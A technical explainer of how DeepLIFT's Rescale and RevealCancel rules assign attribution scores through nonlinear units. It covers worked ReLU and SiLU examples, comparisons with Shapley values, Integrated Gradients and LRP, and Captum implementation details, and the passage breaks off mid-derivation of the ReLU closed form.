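# The Rescale and RevealCancel rules: how DeepLIFT passes attributions through nonlinear units, and where each rule fails

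## Why does a nonlinear unit need an attribution rule at all?

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains one output of a neural network by comparing it with the output on a chosen reference input. It divides the difference among the input features, so that each pixel of an image or each letter of a DNA sequence receives a signed score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) described the method with two rules for the nonlinear parts of a network, the Rescale rule and the RevealCancel rule. The two rules can give different scores for the same network and input.

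### What a network computes

A neural network is a function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit first forms a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it,

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b,$$

where the weights w and the bias b are constants that come out of training. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function f and sends the result, f(z), on to the next layer. The sum z is the unit's pre-activation and f(z) is its activation. A common choice of f is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z): positive numbers go through unchanged and everything else becomes 0. The sigmoid and tanh functions are S-shaped curves that go flat at both ends.

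Nonlinear units make it hard to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs. If every unit only computed a weighted sum, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, and each input's contribution could be read directly from it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of this linear case, in which two investments x₁ and x₂ grow over ten years into a total capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Investing $100,000 and $1,000 yields $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the second figure as $1,000, but the total only works with $10,000.) These two amounts are attributions, or contribution scores, which are signed numbers that each give one input's share of the change in the output.

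The slopes 1.05 and 10 instead show where to put the next dollar, and they rank the investments in the opposite order. A network's slopes are its gradient, the partial derivatives of the output with respect to each input. Backpropagation computes all of them in one backward pass through the network, which made gradients the natural first tool for attribution.

### The reference

The $105,000 contains a hidden comparison with investing nothing. In DeepLIFT the comparison is explicit. The user picks a reference input, or baseline, that stands for some neutral case. Running the network on it gives every unit a reference activation. A unit's difference-from-reference, written Δ, is its activation on the actual input minus its reference activation. If t is the output to explain and x₁, …, xₙ are the inputs, the contributions C have to satisfy

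$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. Other authors call it completeness, or efficiency if they come from game theory.

The user chooses the reference, and the choice changes the attributions. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zero image, because the background of those images is zero. For DNA, they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the scores over several shuffled versions of the sequence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows the dependence with the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, both inputs have risen by the same amount and play the same role, so each gets ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, only the second input has changed, so it gets the full 1. Both attributions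 are valid, because they explain changes from different starting points.

### Where gradients go wrong

With a reference in hand, one could still try to do the sharing with gradients. The usual recipe, gradient×input, multiplies each input by its partial derivative, and on the investment example it gives exactly the right amounts. On a nonlinear unit it can fail badly, and Shrikumar and colleagues show this with two tiny networks. The first has two inputs and computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂):

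| i₁ | i₂ | pre-activation | ReLU output h | y = 1 − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the actual input, the output rises from 0 to 1, and this is the change to explain. But at (1, 1) the pre-activation is −1, in the flat half of the ReLU, so a small change to either input leaves the output the same. Both gradients are 0, and so are both gradient×input scores. This is called saturation. Switching the inputs off one at a time doesn't change the output either, as the middle rows of the table show, because either input alone is enough to keep y at 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) had already pointed out in *Not Just A Black Box*, the first DeepLIFT paper, that a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information.

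Smooth functions also saturate, but less abruptly. Sarpong and Commey use 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Saturation is still a concern for language models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where both gradients are zero although larger inputs would switch the unit on. Whether those zero gradients are a failure depends on the reference. If the reference is (2, 2), the output falls from 2 to 0 and the gradients account for none of the change. If the reference is (−1, −1), the output is 0 at both points, so scores of zero are what one would expect.

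The second network is a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so y = max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99 the output and the gradient are both 0, so gradient×input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so x gets a score of 10.01 and the bias gets −10. The input changed by 0.02 and the output by 0.01, but the score of x jumped by more than 10, which is called the thresholding problem. With a reference of x = 0, DeepLIFT gives x the output's full difference-from-reference because x is the only input. That score is 0 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The bias gets nothing because it is the same for the input and the reference.

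### Multipliers and the chain rule

Both failures come from judging a bent function by its slope at one point. DeepLIFT keeps the backward sweep that makes gradients cheap, but replaces the slopes with ratios of finite changes. The multiplier from x to t is the contribution of x divided by the change in x that produced it:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

In the thresholding example at x = 10.01 the multiplier is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001, where the gradient is 1.

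Multipliers combine across layers just as partial derivatives do. Suppose inputs xᵢ feed units yⱼ, which in turn feed an output z. The chain rule for multipliers is

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}.$$

(Readers who meet the rule in Sarpong and Commey should know that their version, written with contributions, divides by the change in the input where it should divide by the change in the hidden unit.)

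The rule would be of little use if the contributions it produced no longer added up to the output change. To check that they do, multiply by Δxᵢ and sum over the inputs:

$$\sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z} \sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta z.$$

The first step swaps the order of the two sums. The second holds because the contributions to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, and the third because the contributions to z add up to Δz. The same argument extends to deeper networks one layer at a time. It requires only that the contributions to each unit add up to the change in that unit's output, and quite different rules for splitting that change among the inputs satisfy this requirement.

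For weighted sums the split is easy. Write out the sum for the actual input and for the reference, subtract, and the bias cancels:

$$\Delta z = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i.$$

The Linear rule assigns each input the contribution wᵢΔxᵢ, so the multiplier is the weight wᵢ. In the saturating network, the pre-activation goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and each input contributes −1. The last step, y = 1 − h, is also linear, with multiplier −1, so only the ReLU in between still lacks a rule.

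### Two yardsticks: the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients

Two general methods for dividing up a change come up whenever people argue about what that rule should be. The Shapley value is from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Add the players one at a time in a random order, note how much the payoff rises when each one arrives, and average over all the orders. If N is the set of n players and v(S) is the payoff of a group S, player i gets

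$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

To apply this to a model one has to decide what it means for an input to be absent, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that different decisions lead to very different scores. The version closest to DeepLIFT, which they name Baseline Shapley, sets absent inputs to their reference values. With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to the one that Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, write out, here with a superscript 0 for reference values:

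$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1,x_2)-f(x_1^0,x_2)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1,x_2^0)-f(x_1^0,x_2^0)\bigr].$$

For the saturating network, the values in the table above give i₁ an attribution of ½(1 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = ½, and i₂ gets the same.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which keeps the gradient but averages it along the straight line from the reference x⁰ to the input x:

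$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These attributions also add up to the output change. In the saturating network, the line runs through the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each averages ½ and each input again gets ½. In practice, the methods differ in how much computation they need. Exact Shapley values need the model's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of present and absent inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough for Integrated Gradients, and DeepLIFT needs one backward pass.

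Feng and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree for any sum of differentiable one-input functions and for a plain product of the inputs. The two methods differ on min(x₁, x₂). Take the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), so that the output goes from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients gives it 1 and gives x₂ 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched from their reference values to their actual ones. The first input switched adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They also worry that the Shapley value evaluates the model on mixtures of the input and the reference, some of which may be unlike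 anything the model saw in training.

### Sharing one unit's change

The ReLU that lacked a rule has exactly one input, its pre-activation, so summation-to-delta assigns all of the unit's change to that input. But the pre-activation is a sum of many terms, and dividing the change among them is harder because the bend in the function makes the effect of one term depend on the others.

In the saturating network the two terms were equal, so giving each ½ is hard to dispute. Suppose instead that a ReLU has a pre-activation of 0 on the reference, and that on the actual input one term adds 3 and another subtracts 2. The pre-activation and the output are then both 1. The Rescale rule divides that 1 in proportion to the terms, using a single multiplier for everything that entered the unit, which gives 3 and −2. Another method is to add the terms in both orders and average each term's effect on the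 output. If the 3 comes first, the output rises by 3 and then falls by 2. If the −2 comes first, the output stays at 0 and then rises by 1. The averages are 2 for the first term and −1 for the second. These are the Shapley values, and the RevealCancel rule gets the same values here by using separate multipliers for the positive and negative changes.

Both splits satisfy summation-to-delta, since 3 − 2 and 2 − 1 both equal 1, but they follow from different principles. Under Sundararajan and Najmi's Proportionality axiom, if a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the reference is zero, the attributions should be proportional to the inputs. A ReLU is such a function of the terms it sums, so the attributions are 3 and −2, which Integrated Gradients also gives in this case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead require consistency,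 meaning that if a model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs do, that input's score must not fall. They prove that, among additive attributions that sum to the change in output and give absent features zero, only the Shapley value is consistent, and it gives 2 and −1. They also describe DeepLIFT's rules for nonlinear components as intuitive but "heuristically chosen".

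## How does the Rescale rule work?

The Rescale rule covers functions with a single input, such as a ReLU, a sigmoid or a tanh. Write x for the pre-activation that enters the unit, y = f(x) for the activation that leaves it, and x⁰ and y⁰ for their values on the reference. Since x is the only input, its contribution is the whole of Δy, and dividing by Δx gives the multiplier:

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{f(x)-f(x^0)}{x-x^0}.$$

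Up to this point there is nothing to choose. The choice comes when Shrikumar and colleagues split Δx into a positive part Δx⁺, the sum of everything that pushed the pre-activation up, and a negative part Δx⁻, the sum of everything that pushed it down. The Rescale rule uses the same m for both:

$$\Delta y^+ = m\,\Delta x^+, \qquad \Delta y^- = m\,\Delta x^-.$$

The terms 3 and −2 in the earlier example kept their full size because the reference pre-activation was 0, which makes m equal to 1. If the reference were −0.5, the actual pre-activation would be 0.5, m would be ½, and the terms' attributions would be 1.5 and −1.

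### The slope between two points

On a graph of f, m is the slope of the straight line from the reference point (x⁰, y⁰) to the actual point (x, y). It is also the average of the derivative over the interval between them:

$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{1}{x-x^0}\int_{x^0}^{x} f'(t)\,dt.$$

The Rescale multiplier is the average slope of the nonlinearity between the reference input and the actual input. For a sigmoid, it therefore never exceeds ¼, the sigmoid's steepest slope. For a ReLU, whose slope is 0 below zero and 1 above, it is the share of the interval between the two inputs that lies above zero.

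In the saturating network, the ReLU's pre-activation is 1 on the reference (0, 0) and −1 on the input (1, 1). Half of that interval lies above zero, so the multiplier is ½, although the derivative at −1 is 0. The linear steps before and after the ReLU each have a multiplier of −1, so the multiplier from either input to the output is (−1)(½)(−1) = ½, and each input gets ½. At (3, 1) the pre-activation would be −3, the ReLU's multiplier would be ¼, and the inputs would get ¾ and ¼. (Shrikumar and colleagues write in this example that the derivative of y with respect to h is zero. That is a slip: the zero derivative belongs to the ReLU.)

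In the thresholding example, y = max(0, x − 10) with reference x = 0, the multiplier rises smoothly from 0 while the gradient jumps from 0 to 1:

| x | gradient | Rescale multiplier | gradient×input score of x | Rescale score of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 1 | 0.001 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.091 | 11 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.909 | 110 | 100 |

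Far above the threshold the two slopes nearly agree, but the scores still differ by 10, which gradient×input charges to the bias.

### When the change is close to zero

If the pre-activation is the same on the input and the reference, the formula gives 0/0. As x approaches x⁰, the ratio approaches the derivative of f at x⁰, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient instead of the ratio when x and x⁰ are close.

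The multiplier m affects the scores of individual terms even when the unit's output has barely changed. Suppose one term adds 3 to the pre-activation and another subtracts 3. Their scores are 3m and −3m, which sum to 0 whatever m is, so a wrong m gives wrong scores that still pass the summation check.

In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) extend DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier that reads a picture as a sequence. They apply the Rescale multiplier to its one-input functions and use the derivative at the reference wherever Δx is 0. To test their code, they planted four faults in it, one of them a wrong derivative for the Δx = 0 case. The attributions still summed to the change in output despite this fault. They detected it with a different check, moving the reference closer and closer to the input and looking at whether the multipliers converged to the ordinary gradient.

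Rounding can make the multiplier inaccurate when the change in input, Δx, is tiny but not zero. Single-precision numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. If a sigmoid's pre-activation moves from 1 to the next such number, the true change in output is smaller than the gap between neighbouring outputs, so it is rounded to either zero or one whole gap. The computed multiplier is then 0 or 0.5, while the true slope is 0.197. Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, switches to the ordinary gradient when Δx is below 10⁻¹⁰. In single precision, that catches few cases other than Δx = 0, unless the pre-activations are themselves very small. Users can raise this threshold.

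### How the reference sets the slope

For a ReLU with a pre-activation of 2, the multiplier is 2/2 = 1 if the reference is 0 and 2/4 = ½ if the reference is −2. The output rises from 0 to 2 in both cases, so the total to share is the same. But with a reference of −2, the terms that entered the unit add up to 4, so each gets half its size. A reference of −6 would reduce the multiplier to ¼, although the derivative at 2 is 1 whatever the reference.

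Every hidden unit's reference activation depends on the reference input, so the choice of that input affects the slopes of thousands of units. Kakati and Puhan use four random-noise images as references and average the four resulting explanations. Using the mean of the four images as a single reference would give a different result, because the slope is not a linear function of the reference.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Rescale rule and changes only the reference. Its classifiers detect attacks in network traffic. A group of columns encodes each connection's protocol, with a 1 in one column and 0 in the others, so an all-zero reference represents a connection with no protocol. The paper replaces it with a real training record near the decision threshold. Over four datasets,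 DeepLIFT's average score on a faithfulness test, which replaces the top-ranked features with their means, rose slightly from 0.51 to 0.54. DeepLIFT also overtook Integrated Gradients, but mostly because Integrated Gradients fell from 0.57 to 0.43 under its own new settings.

### Activations that dip

The sigmoid, the tanh and the ReLU never decrease. For such functions the Rescale multiplier is never negative, and it is zero only if the function is flat all the way from x⁰ to x. Many recent networks use activations without this property:

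$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x),$$

where σ is the sigmoid and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. According to *Path-conditioned training* (2026), both approximate the ReLU on the positive side, and SiLU has a slightly larger negative dip. SiLU's lowest point is about −0.278, at x ≈ −1.28. A few pairs of points show what the dip does to the multiplier:

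| reference x⁰ | actual x | SiLU(x⁰) | SiLU(x) | multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.762 | 0.881 |
| −3 | −1 | −0.142 | −0.269 | −0.063 |
| −2.51 | −0.5 | −0.189 | −0.189 | 0.000 |

In the −3 to −1 row, inputs that raised the pre-activation get negative scores. This matches the net fall in the output, but raising the pre-activation further from −1 would increase the output.

In the last row, the function drops by 0.09 and climbs back to its starting value, so the multiplier is zero and no credit passes through this unit to anything upstream. Suppose the move from −2.51 to −0.5 is the sum of two terms, 0.5 and 1.51. Adding the 0.5 first lowers the output by 0.049, and adding it last raises the output by 0.080. Its Shapley value is about 0.016, and the other term's is about −0.016. The Rescale rule gives both terms 0. These amounts are small, but a large weight in a later layer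 can magnify them.

### Rescale as a modified gradient

So far the rule has handled one unit at a time. Ancona and colleagues found a compact way to write it for a whole network. The ordinary derivative of an output S with respect to an input xᵢ is a sum over all the paths that lead from xᵢ to S. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the derivatives f′(z) at the units along it, where z is again a pre-activation. Now replace every f′(z) by some other function g(z), and call the result ∂ᵍ:

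$$\frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths } p}\Bigl(\prod w_p \prod g(z)_p\Bigr).$$

They prove that the Rescale attribution of each input is its difference from the reference times one of these modified derivatives:

$$C_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\,\frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g(z) = \frac{f(z)-f(z^0)}{z-z^0}.$$

The result follows from the chain rule for multipliers, which differs from the ordinary one only in the number at each nonlinear unit.

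The Rescale rule is useful mainly because it is easy to implement. Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which goes backwards through the network and multiplies the incoming gradient at each operation by that operation's local derivative. Both let a programmer override the local derivative of chosen operations. To run DeepLIFT, the programmer replaces the derivatives of the activation functions with their Rescale multipliers and leaves the weighted sums and convolutions alone, since their multipliers already equal their derivatives. Ancona and colleagues show a similar override for a related method in five lines of code.

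The override for DeepLIFT needs each unit's values on both the input and the reference, so Captum puts the inputs and references into one double-sized batch. During the forward pass, it records what enters and leaves each activation function. During the backward pass, it multiplies the incoming gradient by Δy/Δx at each activation function, and at the end it multiplies the result by the input minus the reference. Captum stores the recorded values on the activation module itself, so using the same module object twice in a network causes an error.

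### Where Rescale and older methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues use the same notation for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts from the output, whereas DeepLIFT starts from the change in the output. LRP passes this amount backwards, dividing each unit's portion among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations. The ε-LRP variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the modified-gradient form, the ε-LRP attribution is the input times ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ, with g(z) = f(z)/z.

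For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the derivative, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient×input and has the same saturation and thresholding problems.

ε-LRP equals the Rescale rule with an all-zero reference when the network has no biases and its activation function satisfies f(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. An all-zero input then produces zero at every unit, so the Rescale ratio (f(z) − 0)/(z − 0) is f(z)/z, the ratio ε-LRP uses.

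Together, the two results imply that in a ReLU network without biases, the Rescale rule with a zero reference equals gradient×input, and so does Integrated Gradients. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales every pre-activation by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off along the line from zero, and the gradient is constant. With ReLUs, the Rescale rule differs from the plain gradient only because of biases or a nonzero reference. The saturating network has a bias of 1, and the thresholding network has a bias of −10.

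Biases also explain why LRP scores often don't add up to the output. Taking the difference from a reference cancels every constant, whereas LRP starts from the raw output and assigns part of it to the constants. Kakati and Puhan compared the total scores from MambaLRP, an LRP method for the same family of models, with the output being explained. They found median gaps of 31% on a small VMamba model and 19% on a large one. The scores from their own method matched the output difference to about one part in ten million. They warn that the two methods explain different quantities, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

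### Why it is close to Integrated Gradients

The Rescale rule averages each unit's derivative separately and multiplies the averages, while Integrated Gradients averages the whole network's gradient along the straight line from reference to input. The two give identical scores for a network with one hidden layer and a weighted sum as its output, because each pre-activation is then a weighted sum of the inputs. It therefore changes at a constant rate along the line, so the unit's average derivative is exactly Δy/Δx, the Rescale multiplier.

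A second layer breaks the identity. Take

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h + x_2 - 1),$$

with reference (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The pre-activation of h goes from −1 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The pre-activation of y also goes from −1 to 1, and its multiplier is ½ too. The Rescale rule gives x₁ a score of 2 · ½ · ½ = ½ and x₂ a score of 1 · ½ = ½.

Integrated Gradients integrates the gradients of y along the line (2α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The unit h switches on at α = ½, after which the pre-activation of y rises three times as fast and crosses zero at α = ⅔. The gradients with respect to x₁ and x₂ are both 0 before that point and 1 after it, so x₁ gets 2 · ⅓ = ⅔ and x₂ gets ⅓.

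Both pairs of scores add up to 1. Judged against Integrated Gradients, the Rescale rule is wrong because it treats the second unit's pre-activation as if it moved at constant speed, and multiplies two averages where it should average a product. Ancona and colleagues explain that the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients. They still find that the two methods correlate very highly in most of their tests, particularly on simple models, and they recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation. The approximation fails in networks that multiply activations together. Sarpong and Commey state that the methods converge as the input approaches the reference. This doesn't guarantee much in practice, because the reference is usually a blank image or a neutral sequence far from the input.

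### The ratio f(x)/x in language models

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reuses the ratio from ε-LRP to find which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. The direct way to find them is activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt, swaps in one component's activation from a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching avoids those runs by estimating each change as the difference in activation times the gradient. *RelP* keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with LRP coefficients.

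For GELU, their rule treats Φ(x), which equals GELU(x)/x, as a constant in the backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives the general version for any differentiable activation with f(0) = 0, which uses f(x)/x, or f′(0) when x is 0. For SiLU, f(x)/x is σ(x). This general version is the Rescale multiplier with a reference pre-activation of 0 at every unit.

However, RelP differs from DeepLIFT itself in two ways. First, its zero reference is a convention applied to each unit separately, and there may be no actual prompt that produces zero at every unit. Second, it takes the activation differences from a pair of prompts but the slope from only one of them. Suppose that a SiLU unit has a pre-activation of 2 on the original prompt and −1 on the other. RelP's slope is σ(2) = 0.881, which predicts that the unit's output falls by 2.64, but it actually falls by 2.03.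 The Rescale rule with the second prompt as the reference would use a slope of 0.677 and give the correct fall.

With a reference input of 0, Rescale gives SiLU a multiplier of σ(x), which is positive even where SiLU is decreasing. At x = −3, the multiplier is +0.047 but the derivative is −0.088.

Even so, RelP approximates activation patching far better than plain gradients do. Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs that test whether a model can tell who receives an object in a sentence. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks, which contain its GELUs, the correlation was 0.006 for gradients and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement doesn't come from the ratio alone, because RelP also holds the attention weights and the normalisation scale constant.

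How closely RelP agrees with Integrated Gradients seems to depend on the task and on what one compares:

- In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP beats Integrated Gradients in almost all settings, on tasks about subject–verb agreement.
- In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the two methods share 44 of their top 50 neurons in a Pythia model.
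- Li and Subramani, with six tasks and five models, find a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' scores for whole components.

Overlap among the top few neurons is a looser test than agreement on the whole ranking, which may explain part of the gap.

GELU and SiLU meet the condition f(0) = 0, but the sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, and softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is 0.693. The sigmoid and softplus curves therefore miss the origin, and f(x)/x, the slope of the line from the origin to the curve, becomes very large near zero. At x = 0.01 the ratio is about 50 for the sigmoid and 70 for softplus, while the true slopes are 0.25 and 0.5. At x = −0.01 the sigmoid's ratio is about −50, even though the function is always increasing. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels of handwritten digits when the network used sigmoid or softplus units. They suspect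 the cause is these large ratios, which only ε limits. The Rescale rule with a zero reference subtracts f(0) before dividing by x, which gives the sigmoid a multiplier of 0.25 at x = 0.01.

### What Captum supports

According to its documentation, Captum's *DeepLift* class implements only the Rescale rule, and later releases will add RevealCancel. The default reference is zero. Captum applies the rule to ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and softplus, and handles softmax and max-pooling separately. Its current code also handles operations written as plain function calls, such as an exponential or a square, and some operations with two inputs.

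SiLU is not on either list, so Captum uses its ordinary gradient without raising an error. For a SiLU unit that goes from −3 on the reference to 2 on the input, the gradient is 1.09 and the contribution is 5.45, although the output rises by only 1.90. Captum reports the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in the output, which it calls the convergence delta, only if the user requests it.

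## How does the RevealCancel rule work?

RevealCancel gives the positive and negative parts of a pre-activation's change separate multipliers, so the Linear rule first has to sort the terms into those parts. The Rescale rule doesn't depend on this sorting because it gives both parts the same multiplier.

### Sorting the inputs by sign

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the numbers that enter a unit's weighted sum, usually the activations of the layer below. As before, x is the unit's pre-activation and y = f(x) is its output. An input pushes x up if wᵢΔaᵢ is positive and down if wᵢΔaᵢ is negative:

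$$\Delta x^+ = \sum_{i:\,w_i\Delta a_i>0} w_i\,\Delta a_i, \qquad \Delta x^- = \sum_{i:\,w_i\Delta a_i<0} w_i\,\Delta a_i.$$

The sign of the product decides, so an input that fell belongs to the positive part if its weight is negative.

There is a complication in deeper layers. If aᵢ is the output of a lower unit, its change has a positive and a negative part of its own, Δaᵢ⁺ and Δaᵢ⁻. Shrikumar and colleagues keep the two together. Suppose Δaᵢ is 1, made up of +3 and −2, and the weight is 2. The whole contribution of 2 then goes into Δx⁺, where the two pieces account for 6 and −4. So the "positive part" of a pre-activation can contain negative pieces from further down. In terms of multipliers:

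$$m_{\Delta a_i^{\pm}\Delta x^+} = \begin{cases} w_i & \text{if } w_i\Delta a_i > 0\\ \tfrac12 w_i & \text{if } \Delta a_i = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad m_{\Delta a_i^{\pm}\Delta x^-} = \begin{cases} w_i & \text{if } w_i\Delta a_i < 0\\ \tfrac12 w_i & \text{if } \Delta a_i = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The ± means that Δaᵢ⁺ and Δaᵢ⁻ get the same multiplier, so a unit has two multipliers on its pre-activation but only one on its output. This simplifies the backward pass considerably.

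The ½ is for inputs with Δaᵢ = 0, which have no sign and so fit neither group. Shrikumar and colleagues put half the weight of such an input into each group. The two halves add up to wᵢ, and the input's total contribution is still zero because Δaᵢ is. A multiplier of 0 would also leave all the sums intact, but a unit's output can be unchanged because +3 and −3 cancelled inside it, and a multiplier of 0 would cut off everything that produced them. Inputs with Δaᵢ = 0 are common in ReLU networks, where many hidden units are off on both the reference and the input.

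### Averaging over the two orders

Once the terms are in two groups, RevealCancel treats the groups as two players in a Shapley game. Starting from the reference pre-activation x⁰, one can add Δx⁺ first and Δx⁻ second, or the other way round. Each part's share of Δy is its average effect over the two orders:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x)-f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\bigr],$$

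$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0+\Delta x^-)-f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x)-f(x^0+\Delta x^+)\bigr].$$

The multipliers are these shares divided by the changes that produced them:

$$m^+ = \frac{\Delta y^+}{\Delta x^+}, \qquad m^- = \frac{\Delta y^-}{\Delta x^-}.$$

The formulas for Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the two-player Shapley formula from the first section, with f(x⁰) as the payoff when neither player has arrived and f(x) as the payoff when both have.

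DeepLIFT also needs the two shares to add up to Δy. Adding the right-hand sides, the terms f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) and f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancel. What remains is

$$\Delta y^+ + \Delta y^- = \tfrac12\bigl[2f(x) - 2f(x^0)\bigr] = \Delta y.$$

Each order goes from f(x⁰) to f(x) in two steps, so its steps sum to Δy, and averaging the two orders preserves that sum.

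The positive multiplier also has a reading in terms of the previous section, because it is the mean of two Rescale multipliers:

$$m^+ = \tfrac12\left[\frac{f(x^0+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0)}{\Delta x^+} + \frac{f(x)-f(x^0+\Delta x^-)}{\Delta x^+}\right].$$

Both fractions are average slopes of f over an interval of length Δx⁺. One interval starts at the reference input, and the other starts at the input the unit would have if only the negative terms were added to the reference. If there are no negative terms, the two intervals are the same and m⁺ is the Rescale multiplier.

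In that situation m⁻ is 0/0. This is usually harmless because the negative group is empty. But an input with Δaᵢ = 0 still uses m⁻, because it takes half its multiplier from each group. A reasonable value to use is the limit of m⁻ as Δx⁻ approaches zero, which is the mean of the derivatives at x⁰ and x.

Within a group, the inputs share the total in proportion to their terms. An input i in the positive group gets

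$$C_i = w_i\,\Delta a_i\, m^+ = \frac{w_i\,\Delta a_i}{\Delta x^+}\,\Delta y^+.$$

RevealCancel uses the Shapley value to divide Δy between the groups and the Rescale rule to divide each group's share among its inputs. The corresponding formula in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) has an extra factor, Δy/(Δy⁺ + Δy⁻), which equals 1 except when Δy is 0. In that case the factor becomes 0/0 although C_i is still well defined, so anyone turning the formula into code should leave the factor out.

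### The ReLU in closed form

For a ReLU whose reference pre-activation is 0, the formulas simplify a lot. Write P for Δx⁺ and N for the size of Δx⁻, so that x = P − N. The four values of f are then

$$f(0)=0,\quad f(P)=P,\quad f(-N)=0,\quad f(P-N)=\max(0,P-N)=P-\min(P,N).$$

Putting them in gives

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12 P + \tfrac12\bigl[P-\min(P,N)\bigr] = P-\tfrac12\min(P,N),$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\bigl[P-\min(P,N)-P\bigr] = -\tfrac12\min(P,N).$$

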